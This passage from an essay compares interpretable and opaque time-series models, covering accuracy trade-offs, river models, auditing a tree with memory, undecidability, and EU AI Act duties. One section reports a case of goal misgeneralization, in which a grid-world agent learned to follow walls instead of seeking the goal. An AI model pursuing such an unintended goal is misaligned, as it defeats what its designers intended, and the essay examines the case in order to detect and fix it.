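| Neural network on features | Mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation of each signal | no | 95.4% | 82.6% |
| Linear concept model | Averages of named components, such as heart rate above the training average | yes | 81.1% | 63.6% |

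These are the figures in the paper's results table. Its discussion gives 87.4% and 83.4% for the first two seizure results.

Only the linear concept model is readable, because it multiplies each component's average by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Kuschel and colleagues explain the feature network with SHAP, and the LSTM and Transformer with their own post-hoc method, which looks for named components it can remove while keeping the model's output within about 0.01 of the original. Removing the components it marked as unimportant flipped no seizure predictions, but the method selects components whose removal barely changes the output, so this is weak evidence that its explanations are faithful. Kuschel and colleagues write that their approach avoids a trade-off between performance and interpretability, which it does by leaving the opaque model unchanged.

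On the first task, the readable linear model trails the LSTM by 17.9 points. The LSTM beats the feature network by 3.6 points, and the feature network beats the linear model by the other 14.3. The feature network and the linear model differ both in their inputs and in what they can compute, so the 14.3 points can't be attributed to a single cause. A small decision tree on the same features would also have been readable, and it could have combined several thresholds. The experiment didn't include one, so it measures the accuracy lost by using a linear formula on averages, an unusually restrictive kind of readable model.

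Both summaries also discard the order of events. A heart rate that climbs steadily from 75 to 85 has the same mean, minimum, maximum, standard deviation and average size of step-to-step change as one that falls steadily from 85 to 75. Neither the feature network nor the linear model can tell these recordings apart by heart rate, while an LSTM can.

The LSTM's score is probably somewhat too high. The first task had only 14 participants, with two in each test group. For each group, Kuschel and colleagues trained the LSTM from five starting points and kept the version that did best on the same test group used for the final score. If chance differences between runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of five will average about 2.3 points above a typical run. Selection could therefore explain much of the 3.6-point gap, but very little of the 17.9-point gap.

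### Accurate models that are only partly readable

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2026) report in *AnchorMoE* that a model interpretable by design can be more accurate than opaque ones. AnchorMoE cuts a series into segments, and small neural networks called experts score each segment for every possible class. The prediction is a weighted sum of these scores. On 18 public datasets, AnchorMoE had an average accuracy rank of 1.42 among ten models, and the next best model averaged 4.39.

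Ranks do not show how large the differences in accuracy are. On the Cricket dataset, AnchorMoE reached 99.5% accuracy. Xie and colleagues contrast this with 44.9% for FEDformer, a Transformer, but MiniRocket, a much simpler method that applies thousands of fixed filters, reached 98.6%. None of the nine competitors was a recurrent network, so the study cannot show how AnchorMoE compares with an LSTM.

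AnchorMoE is also less readable than its exact sum suggests. A person can see how much each segment added to the score, but the experts that produced those amounts are opaque. The segments also compete for weight. If $s_p$ is the reliability that the model assigns to segment p and $\ell_p$ is the segment's score for a class, the total is

$$u = \sum_p \frac{s_p}{\sum_i s_i}\, \ell_p$$

Suppose segment A has a reliability of 0.8 and a score of 5, and segment B has a reliability of 0.2 and a score of 0. The total is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4, and B contributes nothing. But removing B raises A's weight to 1 and the total to 5. The contributions accurately show how the total was calculated, but they fail Guide Labs' agreement condition because they don't match how the total changes when a segment is removed.

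Boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones, raise a similar problem. In *Energy and Latency First*, Bothe, Saffar and Varshney (2026) used the boosted model LightGBM to predict whether a phone was about to switch to another cell of a mobile network, based on a memory window of eight signal measurements taken 40 milliseconds apart. LightGBM had an F1 score of 0.974, compared with 0.914 for a convolutional network, 0.870 for a Transformer and 0.785 for an LSTM.

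LightGBM's trees had 16,317 leaves in total, so nobody could read the model as a set of rules. The result is better evidence that some sequence tasks need no learned memory, though even that evidence is limited because the signals were simulated and the windows overlapped. Two consecutive windows share seven of their eight measurements, and a random split can put one in the training data and the other in the test data, so a model can score well by memorizing near-copies.

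In *XGBoost "is all you need"*, Zdravković (2024) forecast the heat that a district-heating substation would deliver. The root-mean-square error was 35.7 kW for XGBoost, another boosted-tree method, and 62.1 kW for an LSTM. Both used six past time points, but only XGBoost also received the hour, weekday and month, and only its settings were tuned. Tuning reduced XGBoost's error by just 1 kW, from 36.7 kW. The LSTM's missing calendar information and untuned settings could each have affected its error much more, and the experiment cannot separate these effects from a real advantage of trees.

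### River models with a named memory

The most informative comparison comes from hydrology, because it pits a readable memory against an LSTM's memory on the same real sequences. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards CONUS-Wide ML-Augmented Conceptually-Interpretable Modeling*, modelled daily river flow in 513 basins across the United States. Each memory value in their readable models stands for an amount of stored water:

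$$X_{t+1} = X_t + U_t - O_t - L_t$$

Here $U_t$ is the water coming in, $O_t$ is the water flowing out to the river, and $L_t$ is the water lost, mainly through evaporation. If a basin's soil holds 50 mm, receives 10 mm of rain, releases 6 mm and loses 2 mm, it holds 52 mm the next day. Trained gates set the flows. *Using Machine Learning to Discover Parsimonious and Physically-Interpretable Representations* (2024) matches these gates to the input, forget and output gates of an LSTM, with one extra gate for losses.

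The table shows each model's median skill at predicting river flow. A skill of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

| Model | Memory values | Trained parameters | Median skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soil water only | 1 | 7 | 0.72 |
| Snow only | 1 | 11 | 0.78 |
| Snow and soil water | 2 | 18 | 0.79 |
| Best of nine readable designs for each basin | 1 or 2 | 7 to 27 | 0.85 |
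| LSTM | 5 | 166 | 0.89 |

The readable models come close to the LSTM, at 0.85 against 0.89. However, Wang and colleagues had nine readable designs to choose from for each basin and only one LSTM design. They also trained each model on one basin at a time, and they note that LSTMs trained on many basins together consistently predict better than models built for one site. The readable models would probably have fallen further behind an LSTM trained on many basins.

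Memory values can also stop matching their names. When Wang and colleagues trained the basic snow model to match measurements of snow, its median skill in snowy basins was 0.95. When they trained the same design only on river flow, its median skill at tracking snow in those basins was negative, so the "snow" value matched real snow less well than a constant would. It still helped predict river flow. Training on snow and river flow together made the snow value more accurate but the flow predictions less so. Part of the accuracy lost by making memory readable therefore comes from keeping its label accurate, and a comparison that scores only the final output will miss this.

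### Where a gap comes from

A gap in accuracy can have several causes, and some of them have little to do with readability.

How much accuracy a readable model loses often depends most on its inputs. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested a readable additive model on health-survey answers. It scored 0.8430, while two boosted-tree methods and a neural network scored between 0.8430 and 0.8439. Survey questions already have meanings, so a readable model can use the answers directly. With a raw heart-rate trace, someone must first choose which properties to measure, and any information they leave out is lost. Engineered features do not always help much, though. In the mobile network study, LightGBM scored 0.971 on the raw window and 0.974 with added features.

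Readable models can also lose accuracy when the relevant information lies far back in the sequence. The phone task needed only a third of a second of history, which a short window can cover. Snow can take months to reach a river, and the soil-water model has no separate store for it. Its median skill was 0.53 in the Rocky Mountains, compared with 0.72 nationwide. Adding a suitable memory is a better remedy for this kind of gap than abandoning readable models.

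The accuracy gap between readable models and recurrent networks can depend on the amount of data. Zdravković's LSTM was trained on 5,832 time points from one substation, and he suggests that this was too few for its long-term memory to help. Even if a tree is more accurate than a network on two winters of data, the network might be more accurate with twenty.

Training can also fail to find a good model even when the readable form allows one. Wang and colleagues could not train the basic model with snow and soil water in 39 of the 513 basins, including some in Florida. They suspect that the model leaves out important processes, such as the effects of vegetation, but difficulty in training also seems to be at least part of the problem. In a basin without snow, the model could leave its snow store empty and behave like the soil-water model, which they did train there.

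Finally, some readable forms cannot express the right rule at all. Suppose a machine has two valves, and an alarm should sound when exactly one is open. An additive model gives each valve a contribution, f for the first and g for the second, and sounds the alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold $\theta$. It would need

$$f_{\text{open}} + g_{\text{closed}} > \theta, \qquad f_{\text{closed}} + g_{\text{open}} > \theta$$

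$$f_{\text{open}} + g_{\text{open}} < \theta, \qquad f_{\text{closed}} + g_{\text{closed}} < \theta$$

Adding the two conditions in the first line gives a total above $2\theta$. Adding the two in the second line gives the same total, but requires it to be below $2\theta$. The conditions contradict each other, so more data or better training cannot help. A decision tree with four leaves solves the problem, so the limit applies to additive models, not to all readable models. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that AnchorMoE's additive form makes it harder to capture interactions between segments.

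Restricting a forecaster to linear formulas can also limit its accuracy. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) compares its own forecaster with DLinear, which predicts each future value as a weighted sum of past ones. DLinear did well on weather data but trailed by 18% overall and by 47% on one electricity-transformer dataset. The Temporal Fusion Transformer, whose attention weights people can inspect, trailed by 22% even though it is not linear. Inflexibility therefore cannot explain every loss of accuracy among models described as interpretable.

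De Felice, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that people overstate the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. They accept that accuracy can drop when the named concepts are incomplete, and that strict constraints on how concepts interact can severely limit a model. Their main remedy for incomplete concepts is to add either unnamed variables, as Espinosa Zarlenga did for the bird dataset, or a path that bypasses the concepts. The resulting models are only partly readable, as is Steerling-8B, which they also cite, so these examples do not show that fully readable models can match opaque ones in accuracy.

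Researchers can often tell these causes apart with a few extra runs, by giving both models the same features, lengthening the readable model's window, and repeating the comparison with half the data. If the readable model still makes many errors on its training examples, they can try to build a solution by hand. If they succeed, the problem is that training failed to find a solution. A proof that no solution exists, like the one for the valves, would show that the model's form is too limited.

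### Making the comparison fair

All models should get the same inputs and tuning effort, measured in settings tried or computing time. Researchers should choose the settings on separate validation data and report the average and spread of results over several random seeds. Several seeds don't make up for a small sample, because retraining on the same 14 participants doesn't show how much the result would change with 14 others. Researchers also need to split the data by person, site or period, so that overlapping windows never end up in both the training and test data. Kuschel and colleagues did this by keeping each patient in a single test group.

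Every comparison should include an ordinary model given a window of past inputs. If a boosted model on that window matches the LSTM, the task may not need a learned memory, and a small tree on the same window is the natural readable candidate. If lengthening the window keeps improving the results, a readable model with its own memory becomes a better candidate.

Researchers should score models on the whole sequence, under the conditions in which people will use them. The seizure data contained equal numbers of seizure and non-seizure recordings, but a real day contains almost no seizure activity, so a five-point accuracy gap between two detectors is weak evidence of which one a patient could tolerate. A detector that checks a 60-second window every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day. If its accuracy is 87.8% and both kinds of error are equally common, it wrongly flags about 12% of normal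 windows, which would mean about 350 false alarms a day.

Researchers should also report the size of the model that a person would have to read, including its leaves, memory values and active weights, because a "decision tree" can have eight leaves or 16,317. The most useful result is a curve of accuracy against size, like the one Wu and colleagues drew for their tree penalty, because it shows how much accuracy each extra rule adds.

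### When a two-point loss is worth accepting

Suppose a factory classifies 10,000 sensor recordings a year as normal or faulty. An opaque model that is right 90% of the time makes 1,000 errors, while a readable model that is right 88% of the time makes 1,200. Each uncaught error costs $500, so the opaque model's errors cost $500,000 a year. Engineers can check the readable model's reasoning for $3 per recording, or $30,000 a year.

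| Share of readable model's errors caught | Cost of remaining errors | Total with checking |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $600,000 | $630,000 |
| 10% | $540,000 | $570,000 |
| 25% | $450,000 | $480,000 |
| 50% | $300,000 | $330,000 |

The readable model becomes cheaper once the engineers catch about 22% of its errors. If an error costs only $50, they have to catch about 67%, because checking costs the same while each catch saves less. In that case the factory would probably do better with the opaque model.

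Engineers may also catch some of the opaque model's errors, for instance by looking at the raw signal. If they catch 10% at the same checking cost, that model's total falls to $480,000, and the readable model costs less only if they catch more than 25% of its errors. Checking can also introduce errors. If the engineers catch 25% of the readable model's errors but wrongly overrule 1% of its 8,800 correct answers, the 88 new errors add $44,000 and bring its total to $524,000. None of the comparisons above measured how often people catch or introduce errors, so the factory would have to run a trial with its own engineers.

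The calculation changes again if some errors cost much more than others. Suppose a missed fault costs $5,000 and a false alarm costs $50. If the opaque model's 1,000 errors consist of 100 missed faults and 900 false alarms, they cost $545,000. If the readable model's 1,200 errors consist of 60 missed faults and 1,140 false alarms, they cost $357,000. Although the readable model is two points less accurate, it is the better choice even if nobody checks its reasoning.

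## What an auditor can check

In the factory example, checking a readable model's reasoning was worthwhile only if the engineers caught enough errors. How many they catch depends on which errors they can find by reading the model. The published sign-recall tree is small enough to audit by hand.

### An error found by reading

Marton and Schneider's small tree writes to its memory from only one leaf, and only while the memory lies between -0.23 and 0.13. An auditor can therefore ask which first numbers leave the memory inside that interval. The first write stores tanh(37.63x), so a negative first number x takes the memory below -0.23 only if

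$$x < -\frac{\operatorname{artanh}(0.23)}{37.63} = -\frac{0.2342}{37.63} \approx -0.0062$$

If the first number is -0.005, the memory becomes -0.19. If the delay contains exact zeros, the memory stays at that value until the trigger. The tree then outputs +1 because the memory is above -0.23, but the correct answer is -1. If the first number is -0.007, the memory becomes -0.26 and the tree outputs the correct answer.

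With a noiseless delay, the tree therefore fails on every first number between about -0.0062 and 0. First numbers are spread evenly from -0.5 to 0.5, so this range contains about 0.6% of them.

This error follows from the thresholds and weight that Marton and Schneider print, but they do not report it. Their diagram agrees with the write rule but does not show the error, because it traces a first input of -0.25, forty times further from zero than the edge of the band. The printed thresholds have only two decimals, so the true share is between 0.61% and 0.64%. The paper's perfect scores do not conflict with the calculation, because they come from larger trees with five memory values.

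Noise changes which first numbers the tree gets wrong. In Marton and Schneider's data, the noise averages -0.01, and a noise value of -0.01 adds -0.36 to any memory still inside the writing interval. After a first number of -0.005, this lowers the memory from -0.19 to -0.55 and corrects the tree's answer. After a first number of 0.002, it lowers the memory from 0.08 to -0.28, so the tree outputs -1 when it should output +1. If every noise value were -0.01, the tree would fail on first numbers between 0 and 0.0035 instead.

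The auditor can also prove which first numbers the tree gets right. Once the memory is below -0.23 or above 0.13, the sequence cannot reach a leaf that writes to memory until the trigger arrives. The tree therefore answers correctly for every first number outside the range from -0.0062 to 0.0035, however long the delay, provided the noise never exceeds 0.5. Any higher value would count as a trigger. Under these conditions, the tree can be wrong for at most 0.97% of first numbers.

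Random testing would give a weaker result. A hundred random noiseless sequences would miss the error about 54% of the time. A few thousand would almost certainly find it, but someone would still have to notice that all the failures lie just below zero, and no number of tests would cover every delay. The auditor could also use the rules to find a repair. Multiplying the write weight by ten would make the range of possible errors ten times narrower, and the auditor could prove this before running the tree again.

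### A policy that followed the wall

The sign-recall tree had learned the right rule with a small flaw. Reading a model can also show that it has learned the wrong rule. Marton and colleagues first described such a case in their SYMPOL paper, and Marton includes it in his thesis.

In the DistShift task, an agent in a small grid world must reach a goal without stepping into lava. During training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. SYMPOL's tree solved the task consistently. Each of its tests checks whether a certain object occupies a certain square near the agent, so Marton could draw the whole policy as a set of marked grids. The tree had learned not to step into lava and to keep an empty square on the agent's left, which amounts to following the wall. It had not learned to go around lava or to look for the goal.

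This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns useful skills in training but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. Marton predicted from the tree that the agent would fail if the layout changed. When he moved the goal and the lava to random positions, the agent got stuck. Policies that people could not read failed in the same way.

Marton retrained the tree with the goal and lava in random positions, a technique called domain randomization. The new tree avoids lava and walls, detects the goal and moves to it, and solved the randomized layouts. Because the new policy is also a readable tree, he could check that the rule had changed as well as the score.

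Marton argues that finding the fault in an opaque policy would have required external methods or complex test cases. This seems too strong, because the test that confirmed the fault only moved the goal and the lava, and anyone could run it on a neural network. The advantage was that he could see from the tree which test to run. DistShift is also a task built to provoke this kind of failure, and one case cannot show how often readers would find a fault they were not looking for.

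The tree was the policy itself rather than a surrogate trained to imitate it, so Marton did not have to check whether the wall-following rule was an imitation error.

### How much tree a person can read

Marton calls SYMPOL's trees small and interpretable, citing their average size of 50.5 nodes. He contrasts them with the trees of about 1,000 nodes produced by VIPER, an earlier method that imitates neural networks. He describes the purpose of VIPER's trees as systematic verification rather than interpretability. A computer can do this verification even when a tree is too large for a person to understand.

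Experiments suggest that the number of nodes in a decision tree is at best a rough guide to how easy the tree is to understand. *What Makes Classification Trees Comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) analysed 69 people's answers to 98 survey questions about trees that varied in depth, number of leaves and number of branches at each split. The most important factor was the depth of the deepest leaf that a person had to consult to answer the question. A large tree can therefore be easy to use for a question that concerns only its top few splits.

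The layout of a model also affects how well people can use it. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule...*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) gave people the same kinds of problem in different formats. Those who used decision tables answered more accurately, quickly and confidently than those who used trees or rules. Rewriting a small tree as a table of cases may therefore help an auditor find errors.

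Both experiments used models without memory, and memory probably makes a tree harder to follow than its size suggests. To work out what a tree of depth 4 will output at the seventh step, a reader may have to go through up to 28 tests and keep track of the memory in between.

### Memory values without names

A person can follow a test such as "memory 3 is above 0.4" without knowing what memory 3 stores, and the same is true of the numbered memory states in controller trees. De Felice and colleagues focus on this problem in their February 2026 position paper. They distinguish structural opacity (difficulty following a model's computation) from semantic opacity (difficulty relating that computation to concepts that people in the field use). In their example, an engineer monitoring a machine's temperature thinks about overheating, thermal stress (the total exposure to high temperatures so far)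 and the wear that this stress causes. A model that predicts failure from unnamed memory values is semantically opaque to this engineer, even if every step is easy to calculate.

They propose that a time-series model should be semantically aligned, which places requirements on its variables and on the rules that connect them. Overheating is an instantaneous concept, because it describes the machine now. Thermal stress is a dynamic concept, because the engineer also wants to forecast it. If $U_t$ and $Z_t$ are the model's variables and $C^U_t$ and $C^Z_t$ are the engineer's concepts, alignment requires

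$$P(U_t = C^U_t \mid x_{\le t}) = 1, \qquad P(Z_{t+1} = C^Z_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}) = 1$$

where $x_{\le t}$ is the input so far. Suppose thermal stress is the sum of all degrees above 80 in hourly readings. After readings of 85, 95 and 70, the total is 5 + 15 + 0 = 20, and a memory value called "thermal stress" should be 20 as well. The second equation requires the model's forecast of that value to keep its meaning at the next step. Models of single images have no such requirement, and small errors can build up without it. If each update preserved the meaning with a probability of 98%, independently of the others, the chance that it survived 50 updates would be only 36%.

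The rules that connect the variables must also satisfy the user's constraints. The engineer might require that more thermal stress never reduces the predicted wear. If a dense neural network links correctly named variables, the engineer can read their values but cannot tell how one affected another. A simple linear rule may satisfy the constraint but act on variables that nobody can interpret.

De Felice and colleagues speculate that such a model could be trained by adding three penalties: one for wrong predictions, one for wrong current concept values, and one for wrong concept values at later steps.

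De Felice and colleagues answer four objections, the first of which is that post-hoc explanations are good enough. They reply that such explanations leave users to translate the model's internal workings into their own concepts, and cannot guarantee that the model uses the patterns they show. The first point is convincing, but the second is too general, because RENTT's trees are exactly equivalent to the networks they come from. The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues that De Felice and colleagues cite covers only certain attribution methods.

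Another objection, closer to the argument for trees with memory, is that a model with a simple, visible mechanism is already interpretable. De Felice and colleagues accept this when the inputs are the concepts people reason with. The sign-recall tree meets that condition because its only input is a number whose sign matters. A tree that takes raw heart signals as input does not, because doctors reason about the onset of a fast heartbeat rather than the reading at time step 47.

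The third objection is the loss of accuracy, which they consider overstated. The fourth is that labelling concepts at every time step costs too much. They suggest having language models propose and apply labels, extracting candidate concepts from trained models, or labelling only every few steps. Their main example of labelling at scale is Steerling-8B, which learned its concepts from text. Vibration data may be harder to label because it lacks the words that let a language model recognise, for example, a passage about sport.

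Naming a model's values would make an audit more useful, because an auditor could then check a requirement such as "the alarm sounds whenever thermal stress exceeds 200". But a wrong name is worse than no name, because it can mislead anyone who trusts it. The river model's "snow" value, for example, matched real snow less well than a constant did. An audit therefore has to compare named values with independent measurements.

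### Why some questions have no general answer

Even if a tree's names are perfect, an auditor may have questions about it that no method can settle in every case. As argued below, this follows from Marton and Schneider's update rule, assuming exact arithmetic and trees of any size.

If the tree receives a constant input of 1, a leaf with a write weight of 0.549 adds tanh(0.549) ≈ 0.5 to a memory value, and a leaf with a weight of -0.549 subtracts exactly the same amount. The memory value can therefore serve as a counter in units of 0.5, and a split at 0.25 tests whether it is zero. A second memory value provides a second counter, and a third stores the current line of a program.

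This small program moves everything from counter A to counter B and then stops:

| Current line (value in memory) | Counter A | Output | Change to A | Change to B | Next line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1 (0) | 0.25 or above | 0 | -0.5 | none | line 2 |
| Line 1 (0) | below 0.25 | 0 | none | none | stop |
| Line 2 (0.5) | any | 0 | none | +0.5 | line 1 |
| Stop (-0.5) | any | 1 | none | none | stop |

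If earlier program lines have put three units in counter A, the tree takes six steps to move them and a seventh to detect that A is empty. It outputs 1 at the eighth step. As in any other ReMeDe tree, all the splits are hard and axis-aligned, and every leaf has fixed gates and weights. Longer programs need more leaves and smaller gaps between the values that represent program lines.

A machine with two counters, a list of lines and a test for zero is called a two-counter machine. Marvin Minsky proved in the 1960s that these machines can carry out any computation, given a suitable encoding of the data, so no algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it eventually stops. The tree outputs 1 exactly when its machine stops, so no algorithm can decide for every ReMeDe tree whether it will ever output 1. An auditor therefore has no general method for ruling out that output, even if it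 means "open the valve".

The earlier proof about ReLU networks showed that recurrent networks have the same limitation, so readable splits do not remove it. Questions about individual trees can still be easy to answer. For example, the proof about sign recall covered every delay because the memory freezes after a clear first number.

For trees in general, an auditor can get a definite answer by limiting either the length of the sequence or the memory. With a limit on length, a program can examine every possible series of leaves. A tree with 22 leaves has about 2.5 billion such series over seven steps. The program can skip the many impossible ones, but the number still grows 22-fold with each extra step. Writes that combine several inputs make each series harder to check, because its conditions then contain sums of nonlinear tanh terms.

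Limiting the memory can let an auditor determine which outputs the tree can ever produce, for sequences of every length. The fixed precision of real computers already limits the memory, but five 32-bit values still have about $10^{48}$ possible combinations, too many to check. If the designer restricts each value to -1, 0 or 1, only 243 combinations remain. With ten possible inputs, a program can check all 2,430 transitions and find every possible output. With this restriction, the model can no longer count without limit.

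### Legal duties to explain

The European Union's AI Act contains two relevant duties, neither of which requires a readable model. Providers must make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and must supply clear and complete instructions (Holistic AI, *Article 13*). People can ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements (European Commission, *Article 86*). This right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and education, when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amendment published on EUR-Lex, postponed Article 13 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III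 uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Article 86 kept its original date of 2 August 2026 (Holistic AI, *Article 113*, as amended), but the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then. Article 86 also does not explicitly require an explanation to be faithful to the model, and a clear explanation can misdescribe it.

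### What goes into the audit file

An audit file should let a second person repeat each check and reach the same result. For the sign-recall tree, it could fit on a page: the five rules, the calculation of the error range, and two test inputs on either side of its edge, such as -0.005 and -0.007. Other approaches can supply different evidence:

| Approach | What the file can contain | What the evidence leaves open |
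|---|---|---|
| Small tree with memory | Every rule and write, and sometimes a proof of where the tree fails | What the memory values mean outside the model |
| Finite automaton used as the model | The full transition table, with checks that cover every length | Whether a separate network identifies the input symbols correctly |
| Transformer Program | The code, and the results for every input up to a stated length | Longer inputs |
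| Concept layer | Each concept's exact contribution to a score, and the size of the remainder | How the Transformer computed the concept values |
| Surrogate for a recurrent network | The surrogate, its fidelity, the test inputs and all known disagreements | Inputs unlike those tested |
| Attribution scores | The scores, the method, the baseline and the results of deletion tests | What would happen if an input changed |
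| Opaque network with no explanation | Error rates, and reruns with one input changed at a time | Behaviour on inputs that nobody ran |

The last row can still support a useful claim. If 3,000 random sequences produce no errors, an auditor can state with 95% confidence that the network's error rate is below 0.1% on sequences of that kind. For some purposes, this is more useful than a readable tree that nobody has tested. But the result does not show which inputs cause any remaining errors, and it no longer applies if the inputs change, as they did when Marton moved the goal.

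The file also has to identify the exact model version. When Marton retrained the DistShift policy, he got a different tree, and none of his findings about the first applied to it. A small change to the sign-recall tree's write weight would also move the edges of its error range. With a readable model, the auditor can compare the old and new rules and repeat only the checks that depend on a changed rule. Retraining an opaque network can change all its weights at once, and the auditor then has to repeat every test.
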